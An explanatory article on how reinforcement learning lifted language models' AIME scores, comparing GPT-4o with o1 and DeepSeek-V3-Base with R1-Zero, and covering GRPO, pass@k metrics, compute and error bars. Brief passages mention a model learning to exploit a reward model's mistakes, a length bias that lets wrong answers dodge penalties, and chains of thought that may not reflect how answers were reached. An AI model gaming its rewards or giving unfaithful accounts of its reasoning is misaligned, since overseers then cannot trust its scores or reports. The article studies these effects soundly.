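# How reinforcement learning raised AIME scores without new pretraining

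## The exam, the training stages and the comparison

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, a program scores them, and an update to the model makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and other developers applied it to models that had already finished pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school mathematics exam, then rose by tens of percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about a tenth of the 2024 questions, while o1, the company's first reasoning model, solved about three quarters. DeepSeek's R1 showed a similar jump a few months later. Until then, developers had relied mostly on larger pretraining runs for progress of this size, so the new results raised the question of how much the later training had contributed and how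 much computing it had required.

### The exam

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the AIME as the second round of its contests for school students. It invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and at least the top 5% on the AMC 12, the two multiple-choice papers of the first round. The AIME has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. There are two papers a year, AIME I and AIME II. AIME II is an alternate for students who cannot make the first date, and a student may sit only one. AI developers usually give a model both, so "AIME 2024" in their results tends to mean 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

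Students use the exam to qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a nine-hour, six-problem proof exam that helps to select the national team. MAA ranks candidates by their AMC 12 score plus 20 times their AIME score, so a perfect AIME adds 300 points to a first-round score that cannot exceed 150. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, reports on its *AIME* leaderboard (2026) that the median is historically four to six correct answers out of 15. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that runs models on newly released contests, puts the top 1% of human participants at 84.4% on the 2025 exam.

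Integer answers are easy to mark by program. The program takes the number at the end of the model's response, normally in a box that the prompt asks for, and compares it with the key. Marking is harder for contests whose answers include fractions or radicals. For those, Balunovic and colleagues wrote a parser that converts each answer into a symbolic expression, and they checked by hand the cases where the parser and a second language model disagreed. Guessing hardly helps on the AIME, since a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The format's weakness is that the program checks only the answer, so a model that reaches 204 by pattern recognition or brute enumeration gets the same credit as one that derives it.

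### From base model to reasoning model

Pretraining starts from random weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network, and trains the network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large text collection. The resulting base model has most of the finished system's ability in language, mathematics and code, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. R1 starts from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active for any one token. That model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

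Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a much smaller set of chosen example answers, which it learns to imitate. The most visible change is that the model now answers in the style of the examples. The quality of its answers also depends on theirs. DeepSeek-AI argues that solutions written by people often leave out reflection and checking, and that imitating them can keep a model from finding better ways to reason.

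Reinforcement learning rewards the model for its own answers instead of giving it answers to imitate. For mathematics, the developer needs only problems with known results and a program that compares the model's final answer with them. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples a group of answers to each problem and computes an advantage for each answer, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the other six less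 likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

The method therefore needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek-AI credits the mathematics and code in the pretraining text with giving its base model that ability. Training changes how often successful lines of reasoning appear and, in the models discussed here, how long they are. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought, its intermediate working, before giving an answer. Ordinary chat models, such as the released version of DeepSeek-V3, had usually gone through some reinforcement learning too, often with rewards that reflect human preferences, so the distinction between "before" and "after" reinforcement learning is not clear-cut.

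### Three ways to count a correct answer

Take three questions and let a model attempt each of them five times.

| Correct answer | The five attempts | Correct attempts | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 | 312, 312, 312, 312, 300 | 4 of 5 | 312 |
| 58 | 58, 58, 29, 85, 116 | 2 of 5 | 58 |
| 640 | 320, 320, 320, 320, 640 | 1 of 5 | 320 |

The same fifteen answers give three different scores. Pass@1, the share of attempts that are correct, is 7 out of 15, or 47%. Cons@5, the score by majority vote, is 2 out of 3, or 67%, because the most common answer is right on the first two questions. Pass@5, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, is 100%.

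Voting helps on the second question, where the errors scatter, and hurts on the third, where the model keeps making the same mistake. It uses five times as much inference compute, the computing spent on answering, but needs no answer key. To benefit from pass@5, a user must be able to tell which of the five attempts is correct, so that metric is closer to a measure of what the model is capable of solving.

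In practice, pass@1 is nearly always an average over repeated runs. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 32 answers per problem, averages their scores for pass@1 and estimates pass@8 from the same 32. The standard estimator of pass@k is the probability that a random subset of k attempts includes a correct one. For the third question above with k = 2, 4 of the 10 possible pairs include a correct attempt, so the estimate is 40%. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) instead uses voting to reduce 240 answers to 30 predictions, one for each question of AIME 2026.

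Mixing up these metrics can hide the entire effect of post-training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives pass@32 scores between 90.0% and 96.7% on AIME 2026 for three base models. Finished reasoning models score about as high on the same exam with one attempt per question.

### Units of compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. Training is usually estimated to take 6 FLOP per active parameter, or weight, per training token. Running the token through the network takes about 2 of the 6, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about 4. For DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In reinforcement learning, the model must first write the answers it will learn from. Writing only requires running tokens through the network, so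 it adds about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token to the compute for the update.

Developers more often publish GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they were in use. Converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires guessing what fraction of their peak speed the chips reached. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour at 40% of its peak, and a quarter of that at 10%. Generating long answers token by token tends to use a small fraction of a chip's peak speed, so an hour of reinforcement learning usually involves fewer operations than an hour of pretraining on the same hardware.

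A compute-indexed curve relates such figures to exam scores. It plots a model's expected score against its training compute, with compute normally on a logarithmic scale. For an exam scored from 0 to 100%, the natural shape is a flattened S. Epoch AI, a research organisation, fits S-shaped curves to many benchmarks, although it uses its own index of general capability instead of compute. It points out that near either end of the curve, a wide range of capability corresponds to almost the same score. A model that gains 50 points from a little extra training lands far above the curve for earlier models, which makes fitting such curves a problem in its own right.

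### What a comparison has to hold constant

A fixed-pretraining comparison looks at the scores of two models that start from the same pretrained weights, one with some added training and one without it. Two products from one company may well have different base models, so outsiders can be sure the starting weights match only if the developer publishes them or states the models' lineage.

A fair comparison also has to use the same year's exam. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human participants' scores to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models did better on the 2024 questions than their 2025 results would predict, often by 10 to 20 points. The likely reason is contamination, since the older questions and their solutions had been online long enough to enter the training data.

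A small change to the prompt can change a score substantially. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the MathArena project, describes how Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of Google's own figures until the team deleted "think step by step" from their prompt. For the reasons above, the number of attempts and the way of combining them must also match. The token limit, which caps the length of a response, must match too. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) follows the common rule of marking every response that hits the limit as wrong. Under this rule, a tight limit penalises a reasoning model far more than the terse model it came from.

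With all this held constant, the difference in score measures the effect of the added training. Part of that effect may come from longer answers, because models with the same length limit can still write answers of different lengths. Separating the effect of better reasoning from that of longer reasoning requires further tests at matched lengths. If the added training included both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, measuring the effect of each requires a score for the model between the two stages.

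### How much thirty questions can tell

If we treat one year's exam as 30 random draws from all the questions that MAA might have set, and a model would solve a share p of those questions, its score on a single run has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/30). At p = 50%, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 68%. At 90%, it is still 5.5 points.

Running the same exam many times removes only part of this error. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of success on half of all such questions and a 10% chance on the rest. One run has a standard error of 9.1 points. Averaging 64 runs lowers it to 7.3, and more runs barely reduce it further, because the error from the choice of 30 questions remains. If a model always solves half of all such questions and never solves the other half, repeating the exam doesn't reduce the error.

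Published error bars often ignore this. Balunovic and colleagues divide p(1 − p) by the total number of answers, four per question, which at 50% gives 4.6 points for a 30-question exam. That treats four answers to one question as answers to four different questions. They also drew 100 solutions per problem from several models and found that averages over four runs varied little, but they kept the questions fixed, so they did not test how much scores would change on another year's exam. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, resamples whole questions together with all their answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 139 of 150 answers right on AIME 2026, or 92.7%, and Moon's interval runs from 83% to 100%, twice as wide as the simpler formula would give.

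Comparisons on the same questions are more reliable, since a hard exam lowers both scores. When Moon ran Sonnet 5 under two settings, the interval around each score spanned about 17 points, but the interval for the difference between them went only from −2.7 to +4.7. A jump of 40 points or more is far too large to be due to chance on a 30-question exam. A three-point gap between two models is a difference of one question, which supports almost no conclusion.

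### Where the scores stand now

By late 2026 the leading models score so close to the maximum that the exam has little room left to measure improvement. In July, Moon recorded 30 correct answers out of 30 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 28 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on AIME 2026, the newest edition, with one attempt per question. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) listed GLM 5.2 at 99.2%, Beam at 97.7% and Inkling at 97.1%, all open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their weights.

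Vals AI has stopped running its AIME test on new models. Dekoninck and colleagues also retired theirs after GPT-5.5 reached 97%, and now rank the leading models on problems from recent research papers. They still consider the exam useful for evaluating smaller models and measuring what a new training method adds.

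## GPT-4o and o1

The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 comes from *Learning to reason with LLMs*, a research post OpenAI published on 12 September 2024. That day OpenAI also released o1-preview, which it described as an early version of o1, and o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The post reports scores for o1 itself, which OpenAI did not release until 5 December.

In the post, OpenAI wrote that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the process was highly data-efficient. Two charts show o1's pass@1 on the AIME rising with training compute and with the compute used to answer, but OpenAI did not disclose the amount of either. It also did not name the base model or describe the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems. OpenAI showed users a summary of the chain of thought and hid the raw version, citing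 competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

Outsiders had to guess at the rest. ARC Prize, which runs a puzzle-solving competition for AI, guessed in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published a day later, that rewards came from automatic checking in mathematics and code and from human labels for less formal tasks.

### The AIME scores

An appendix to the research post gives these scores on AIME 2024, in percent:

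| Model | pass@1 | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 |

In the body of the post, however, OpenAI gives GPT-4o an average of 12%, or 1.8 questions out of 15. This matches neither figure in the appendix, and OpenAI does not explain why in the post. OpenAI evidently had more than one set of results for GPT-4o. *OpenAI o1-mini* (OpenAI, 2024), a post published the same day, gives GPT-4o 53.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the appendix gives it 50.6%. On a 30-question exam, the difference between 9.3% and 12% is less than one question. It hardly affects a jump of more than 60 points, but it does affect the ratio, since o1 solved eight times as many questions as GPT-4o according to the appendix and about six times as many according to the text.

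In the product announcement, *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*, OpenAI (2024) wrote that GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems and "the reasoning model" 83%. These are rounded cons@64 scores, but the announcement does not mention that they come from majority votes over 64 answers. *Nature* repeated the pair without that detail, in a passage reproduced in HumanProgress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Ahmed El-Kishky, one of the researchers behind o1, also quoted the pair three weeks later in a recorded talk, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024).

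The size of the jump therefore depends on which two numbers a reader picks:

| Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | o1-preview, one attempt | 35.3 |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | o1, one attempt | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o, vote over 64 | o1, vote over 64 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | o1, vote over 64 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | o1, best of 1,000 by a scoring function | about 84 |

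The last two gains compare scores on different metrics, so part of each comes from allowing only o1 to answer each question more than once. The 65.1-point gain is the most useful for judging the effect of training, because both models had one attempt per question and the later model is the finished o1.

The top score, 93% or 13.9 questions out of 15, required 1,000 answers to every problem. OpenAI ranked the answers with a learned scoring function but did not explain how it had trained that function. It published no such score for GPT-4o, so the 93% has no baseline for comparison. A programming result in the same post suggests that selection can matter a good deal. OpenAI gave o1 further training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points with a selection strategy that included a learned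 scoring function. Choosing the submissions at random would have earned 156 on average.

### The comparison with students

OpenAI says in the first paragraph of its post that o1 places among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME. Further down, it links that rank to the score of 13.9, for which o1 generated 1,000 answers per problem, while a student gets only one attempt.

The rank may still be roughly right for a single attempt. In the o1-mini post, OpenAI wrote that the model's 70.0%, which it rounded to 11 of 15 questions, would place it in approximately the top 500. If so, o1's single-attempt average of 11.1 questions would earn a similar rank, and 13.9 would rank well above it. OpenAI gives no source for either conversion. It also wrote that 13.9 was above the cutoff for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, but that cutoff also counts an AMC score, which OpenAI did not report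 for o1.

GPT-4o averaged 1.4 correct answers out of 15 with a single attempt per question, well below the historical median of four to six that Vals AI reports. By OpenAI's conversion, o1 scored about as well as the 500th-best student.

### How long the models took

Unless the post specifies otherwise, OpenAI ran o1 at its "maximal test-time compute setting". GPT-4o had no such setting. The 65-point gain therefore reflects both the training and very long answers. OpenAI did not publish how many tokens either model used, or a score for o1 at GPT-4o's usual length. It showed that accuracy rises with test-time compute, so a lower setting would have produced a smaller gain.

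ARC Prize argued that once the compute used to answer can vary, no single benchmark score is objective, and that comparisons need to include efficiency. On the 400 public puzzles of its ARC-AGI benchmark, GPT-4o scored 9% in 30 minutes, while o1-preview scored 21.2% in 70 hours. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model without reasoning training, scored 21%, also in 30 minutes.

The advantage was much clearer on mathematics. Epoch AI's *o1-preview*, a page of test results, lists 31% for o1-preview and 6% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice papers in the AIME format. The gain was 25 points, compared with 35 for the same two models in OpenAI's appendix, but in both cases o1-preview solved about five times as many questions as GPT-4o. The improvement OpenAI reported was therefore not limited to the 2024 exam or to its own testing.

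### Gains on other tests

The gains in the rest of the appendix are smaller. MATH is a collection of competition problems, most of them easier than AIME problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. All scores are pass@1.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 74.4 | 65.1 | 72% |
| MATH | 60.3 | 94.8 | 34.5 | 87% |
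| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 77.3 | 26.7 | 54% |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 90.8 | 2.8 | 23% |

Some of the contrast is due to the starting scores. GPT-4o could gain at most 12 points on MMLU and more than 90 on the AIME. The last column adjusts for this by showing the percentage reduction in error rate from GPT-4o to o1. By that measure, the improvements on the AIME and MATH are similar, and the improvement on MMLU is still much smaller. The MMLU figure is uncertain because the appendix gives o1-preview 92.3% and o1 90.8%, while the o1-mini post reverses the two scores. If the appendix is wrong, the gain is 4.3 points and the error rate fell by 36%.

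Gains varied just as much between subjects within GPQA Diamond, at 33.3 points in physics, 24.5 in chemistry and 7.6 in biology. This is probably because physics questions more often require a long calculation, in which a model can find and correct a mistake, whereas a missing fact in biology is hard to recover by reasoning. o1 also improved more over o1-preview on the AIME (29.8 points) than on GPQA Diamond (4.0 points). Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. The AIME is therefore close to the best case for this kind of training, and the 65-point gain on it overstates how much o1 improved in general.

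### Whether o1 started from GPT-4o

Neither OpenAI's launch posts nor the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) names the model from which o1's reinforcement learning began. The card lists public data, licensed data and in-house datasets as pretraining material for o1 and o1-mini, with reasoning data and scientific literature among the key components. Its phrase "the base model remained the same" refers only to small adjustments between a near-final version of o1 and the releases that followed.

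OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts came closest to confirming that o1 is GPT-4o with reinforcement learning on top, in Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *9 Years to AGI* (2025). According to a Chinese transcript, *九年內實現AGI* (2025), Roberts said that GPT-4o's compute was all pretraining and that OpenAI then added some RL compute for o1. His description most naturally reads that way, but it would also fit a separate base model of about the same size. Roberts also called his slide schematic, and it cannot be exact, because GPT-4o, as a released chat model, had post-training too.

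Other remarks by staff leave the question open. According to Futurism, Jerry Tworek, OpenAI's research lead, told The Verge that o1 had a completely new optimisation algorithm and a new dataset tailored to it. The dataset could be the problems used for reinforcement learning or something the model saw earlier. At the October talk, an audience member asked whether changes in the training data could explain the improvement. Giambattista Parascandolo, another o1 researcher, answered that the same data would not have worked as well without the new algorithm, which doesn't rule out new data.

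Outside analysts are more definite. Epoch AI calls GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1 and thinks o1 most likely took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and AJ (2025) state as fact that OpenAI "conducted RL on GPT-4o to get o1", but they give no source. They may have had private information or made a reasonable inference, and a reader cannot tell which.

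SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, also provides some indirect evidence that GPT-4o and o1 share a base. A model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, so two models with the same base should know similar things. According to the system card, GPT-4o scores 38%, o1-preview 42% and o1 47%, while GPT-4o mini scores 9% and o1-mini 7%. These results are consistent with a shared base if longer reasoning helps a model recall facts or reject wrong ones, but they are also consistent with o1 having a somewhat better base.

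The evidence from o1-mini is mixed on whether o1 received specialised pretraining. OpenAI optimised o1-mini for science and mathematics during pretraining, and Hongyu Ren explained at the October talk that the team had given reasoning data more weight. OpenAI was therefore willing to change the pretraining of a reasoning model. But in the o1-mini post, OpenAI contrasts this approach with o1, which it describes as a large model with broad knowledge from vast text datasets. That contrast would be odd if o1 had also received specialised pretraining.

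GPT-4o and o1 probably share a base model, but this is unconfirmed, so the comparison may not hold pretraining fixed. Even if they do share one, o1's reinforcement learning may not have started from GPT-4o. OpenAI may have trained the two models separately from the same base, in which case 9.3% is only GPT-4o's score, and o1's score before reinforcement learning is unknown.

A different base model would probably explain little of the jump. On the OTIS Mock AIME, Epoch AI lists 6% for GPT-4o, 7% for Anthropic's June 2024 model and 10% for Meta's July 2024 model. The three companies pretrained these models separately, yet all of them scored far below o1-preview's 31%. The main exception would be a base that OpenAI had prepared for reinforcement learning by adding reasoning data, as it did for o1-mini. Such a base might initially score no better than GPT-4o but gain far more from the same training.

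## DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

R1-Zero is the cleanest example, among those whose details are public, of reinforcement learning raising AIME scores without new pretraining. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded it only for correct answers and for following a simple format. Anyone can download both models. Pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This 62.3-point gain is almost as large as the 65.1-point gap between GPT-4o and o1. R1-Zero certainly started from the same pretrained weights as the model it is compared with, while outsiders do not know which weights o1's reinforcement learning started from.

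DeepSeek released R1-Zero in January 2025 alongside R1, the finished product, which also went through supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a preprint that the company later revised and expanded, describes both models. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025.

### The rewards and the problems

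DeepSeek-AI prompted the model to reason first and then answer, with each part between its own pair of tags. The prompt included no advice on how to solve problems, because DeepSeek-AI wanted to see what the model would develop by itself. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A separate format reward encouraged the model to keep its reasoning between the tags. DeepSeek-AI did not use a neural reward model, a network trained to score answers, because the model being trained may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes during a long training run.

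DeepSeek-AI reports that the reasoning problems included about 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 17,000 programming-contest problems. The mathematics problems ranged from regional contests to international olympiads. DeepSeek-AI left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. R1-Zero was therefore trained on problems much like those on the AIME, although all the mathematics problems came from competitions held before 2023.

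### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Developers had mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This is difficult for long reasoning because the model may later correct what it has written. GRPO removes the second network and compares each answer with other answers to the same question.

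For R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program gave them the rewards r₁ to r₁₆. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The four positive advantages add up to 6.9 and the twelve negative ones to −6.9. If all 16 answers follow the required format, the format reward raises every reward by the same amount, so subtracting the mean cancels the increase.

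The update then adjusts the weights to increase the average, over the 16 answers, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − βDᵢ

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights used to generate it. These weights differ because the model generates many answers before it is trained on any of them. In a similar run on a 32-billion-weight model, DeepSeek had the model generate 8,192 answers and then made 16 updates, each on 512 of them, so the weights had changed 15 times by the last update.

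The clip function keeps any one answer from having too much influence. If ε is 0.2, a correct answer stops contributing once it is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it, and a wrong answer stops once it is 20% less likely. Dᵢ is a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, and β sets its weight. DeepSeek-AI periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest model, so the penalty slowed the drift away from V3-Base but did not limit the total drift.

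GRPO alone does not explain the size of the jump. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised a fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model's score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, from 46.8% to only 51.7%. DeepSeek-AI later compared GRPO with PPO on MATH using a 16-billion-weight model, and carefully tuned PPO scored nearly as well.

### Why the base model must sometimes succeed

The advantages depend on how many of the 16 answers are correct:

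| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when few others in its group are correct, and the model learns no mathematics from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. DeepSeek therefore needed to start with a model that could already guess fairly well, as Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, pointed out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

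If a model solves a question once in a hundred attempts, about 15% of its groups of 16 answers will include a correct one, compared with only 1.6% if it solves the question once in a thousand attempts. A question that the model never solves uses computing time without contributing to training. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models with DAPO, drops the format reward on the grounds that it can hinder exploration.

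In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base and several smaller base models on 500 MATH questions, with eight attempts at each, and concluded that all of them found enough correct answers for reinforcement learning to work. The AIME is much harder, and DeepSeek-AI reported that its early experiments with two models, of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, brought no meaningful improvement. These models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek-AI saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion weights or more.

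### The run and the AIME curve

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers to some 333,000 questions, counting repeats. According to DeepSeek-AI, accuracy on AIME 2024 climbed steadily during training, from an average of 4.7 of the 30 questions per attempt (about 16%) to 23.4 (78%). The final score is about twice the human competitors' average of 37.8%. A majority vote over 64 answers raised R1-Zero's score to 86.7%, or 26 questions. The single-attempt and majority-vote scores are each about 3.5 points higher than those OpenAI had reported for o1 in September 2024.

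The first version of the preprint, from January 2025, reported a final pass@1 of 71.0%, with the same 86.7% for voting. The 6.9-point difference is about two questions. It is unlikely to be due to chance, since DeepSeek averaged 16 answers per question for its first training curve, which leaves a sampling error of about two points. The two figures probably come from different checkpoints or test settings, although R1-Zero's score on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, is 95.9% in both versions. Even with the lower figure, the gain is 55.4 points.

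DeepSeek-AI limited answers to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the limit to 65,536. Both accuracy and answer length jumped after the change. An answer that reaches the limit usually has no final result to check, so it earns no accuracy reward, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. The old limit had therefore discouraged the longest solutions, and some of them could now finish. But DeepSeek-AI used a limit of 32,768 tokens for its benchmark tests. If that limit also applied to the final score of 77.9%, the score does not depend on answers longer than the original limit.

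DeepSeek used the AIME as its main validation set during development, so it may have chosen models and settings partly because they did well on this exam. Such selection can add a few points to a final score, but hardly 60.

A base model may also fail a question because it doesn't try to answer it. Liu and colleagues found that without a prompt template, V3-Base was the least likely of the models they tested to answer a question instead of continuing the text. Some of the rise from 15.6% could therefore come from learning to respond properly. Their comparison of V3-Base with R1-Zero on MATH suggests that this contribution was small, because reinforcement learning corrected most of the wrong answers while the number of badly formatted responses went up.

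### Longer answers and harder problems

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Liu and colleagues measured the average length, in characters, of complete responses to the 500 MATH questions:

| Response | V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

The improvement was greatest on hard problems. MATH has five levels of difficulty, and DeepSeek-AI tracked accuracy on each. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. On level 4 it rose from about 78% to 95%, and on level 5 from about 55% to 90%. This pattern is consistent with longer reasoning helping most on problems that take many steps, but easy problems also had less room for improvement.

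In the first preprint, DeepSeek-AI wrote that the growth in thinking time was "not the result of external adjustments" but developed within the model. Doubling the length limit was an external adjustment, but it came late in the run, so it cannot explain the earlier growth.

Liu and colleagues propose another cause, in the algorithm itself. As they write out GRPO, the update divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, and a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long. The model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty by making its wrong answers longer. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with and without this division. With the division, answers kept growing even after the reward had begun to level off. Removing it made wrong answers much shorter without lowering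 accuracy.

Whether this affected R1-Zero is uncertain. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by length, but DeepSeek has not released its training code. The table above shows no sign of the bias, since correct and incorrect responses grew by the same factor. That comparison is imperfect, because the questions R1-Zero still gets wrong are harder than those V3-Base got wrong.

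### The "aha moment"

The most famous passage in the first preprint comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, which was asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. A little later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek-AI presented this as the model learning to rethink its approach, a strategy that came from reinforcement learning and that nobody had taught it.

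The example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because a reader cannot tell whether starting again helped. The first attempt's fourth-degree equation is correct. It factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, and discarding the false solutions gives the answer. In the lines that DeepSeek-AI printed, the second attempt repeats the same squaring and then breaks off.

Liu and colleagues object that the model already showed self-reflection before reinforcement learning. They ran V3-Base with R1-Zero's prompt and found responses containing "Aha", "wait" and remarks about verifying the problem. In one, the model writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" while answering a question about Pascal's triangle. They counted a response as self-reflection only if a search for phrases such as "double-check" and "think again" flagged it and GPT-4o mini agreed. By this measure, V3-Base produced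 a fair amount of self-reflection, and R1-Zero produced more.

DeepSeek-AI did its own count of ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "but" and "however", and found that their number rose five- to sevenfold over the run. The responses that Liu and colleagues measured grew about eightfold, so the words may not have become more frequent relative to the length of the text, although the two measurements used different questions. "Wait" followed a different pattern. It was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI takes this as a sign that the model learns particular forms of reflection at particular stages, but the spikes came at about the time it doubled the length limit, which gave the model more room for second attempts.

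These findings are compatible if V3-Base occasionally corrected itself and reinforcement learning made self-correction common. GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces from time to time, so a completely new behaviour would first have to appear by chance. The evidence therefore better supports the view that reinforcement learning amplified self-correction than the view that self-correction emerged during training. Researchers have used pass@k to study the separate question of whether reinforcement learning also amplified an existing ability to solve the problems.

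Self-reflection does not always mean better answers. Liu and colleagues took the questions on which R1-Zero reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. In nearly half the cases, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Reflection may still help, since a model may check its work more often in attempts that are already going wrong. Liu and colleagues also allow that reflection may have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

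Science News reports a more general objection from Kambhampati. Training rewards every token of a correct answer equally, including those in detours and dead ends, so he argues that it gives no reason to think the written steps describe how the model reached its result. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek toned down its descriptions of the model in human terms after referees' comments.

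### Effects on other tests

Because V3-Base and R1-Zero share their pretraining, the difference between them on other tests also comes from the added training. These scores are from DeepSeek-AI's comparison, except for the base model's AIME score, which is the first point on the training curve:

| Test | V3-Base | R1-Zero | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 77.9 | +62.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20.1 | 30.3 | +10.2 |
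| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 64.4 | 68.9 | +4.5 |
| MMLU | 87.1 | 88.8 | +1.7 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 58.6 | 46.6 | −12.0 |

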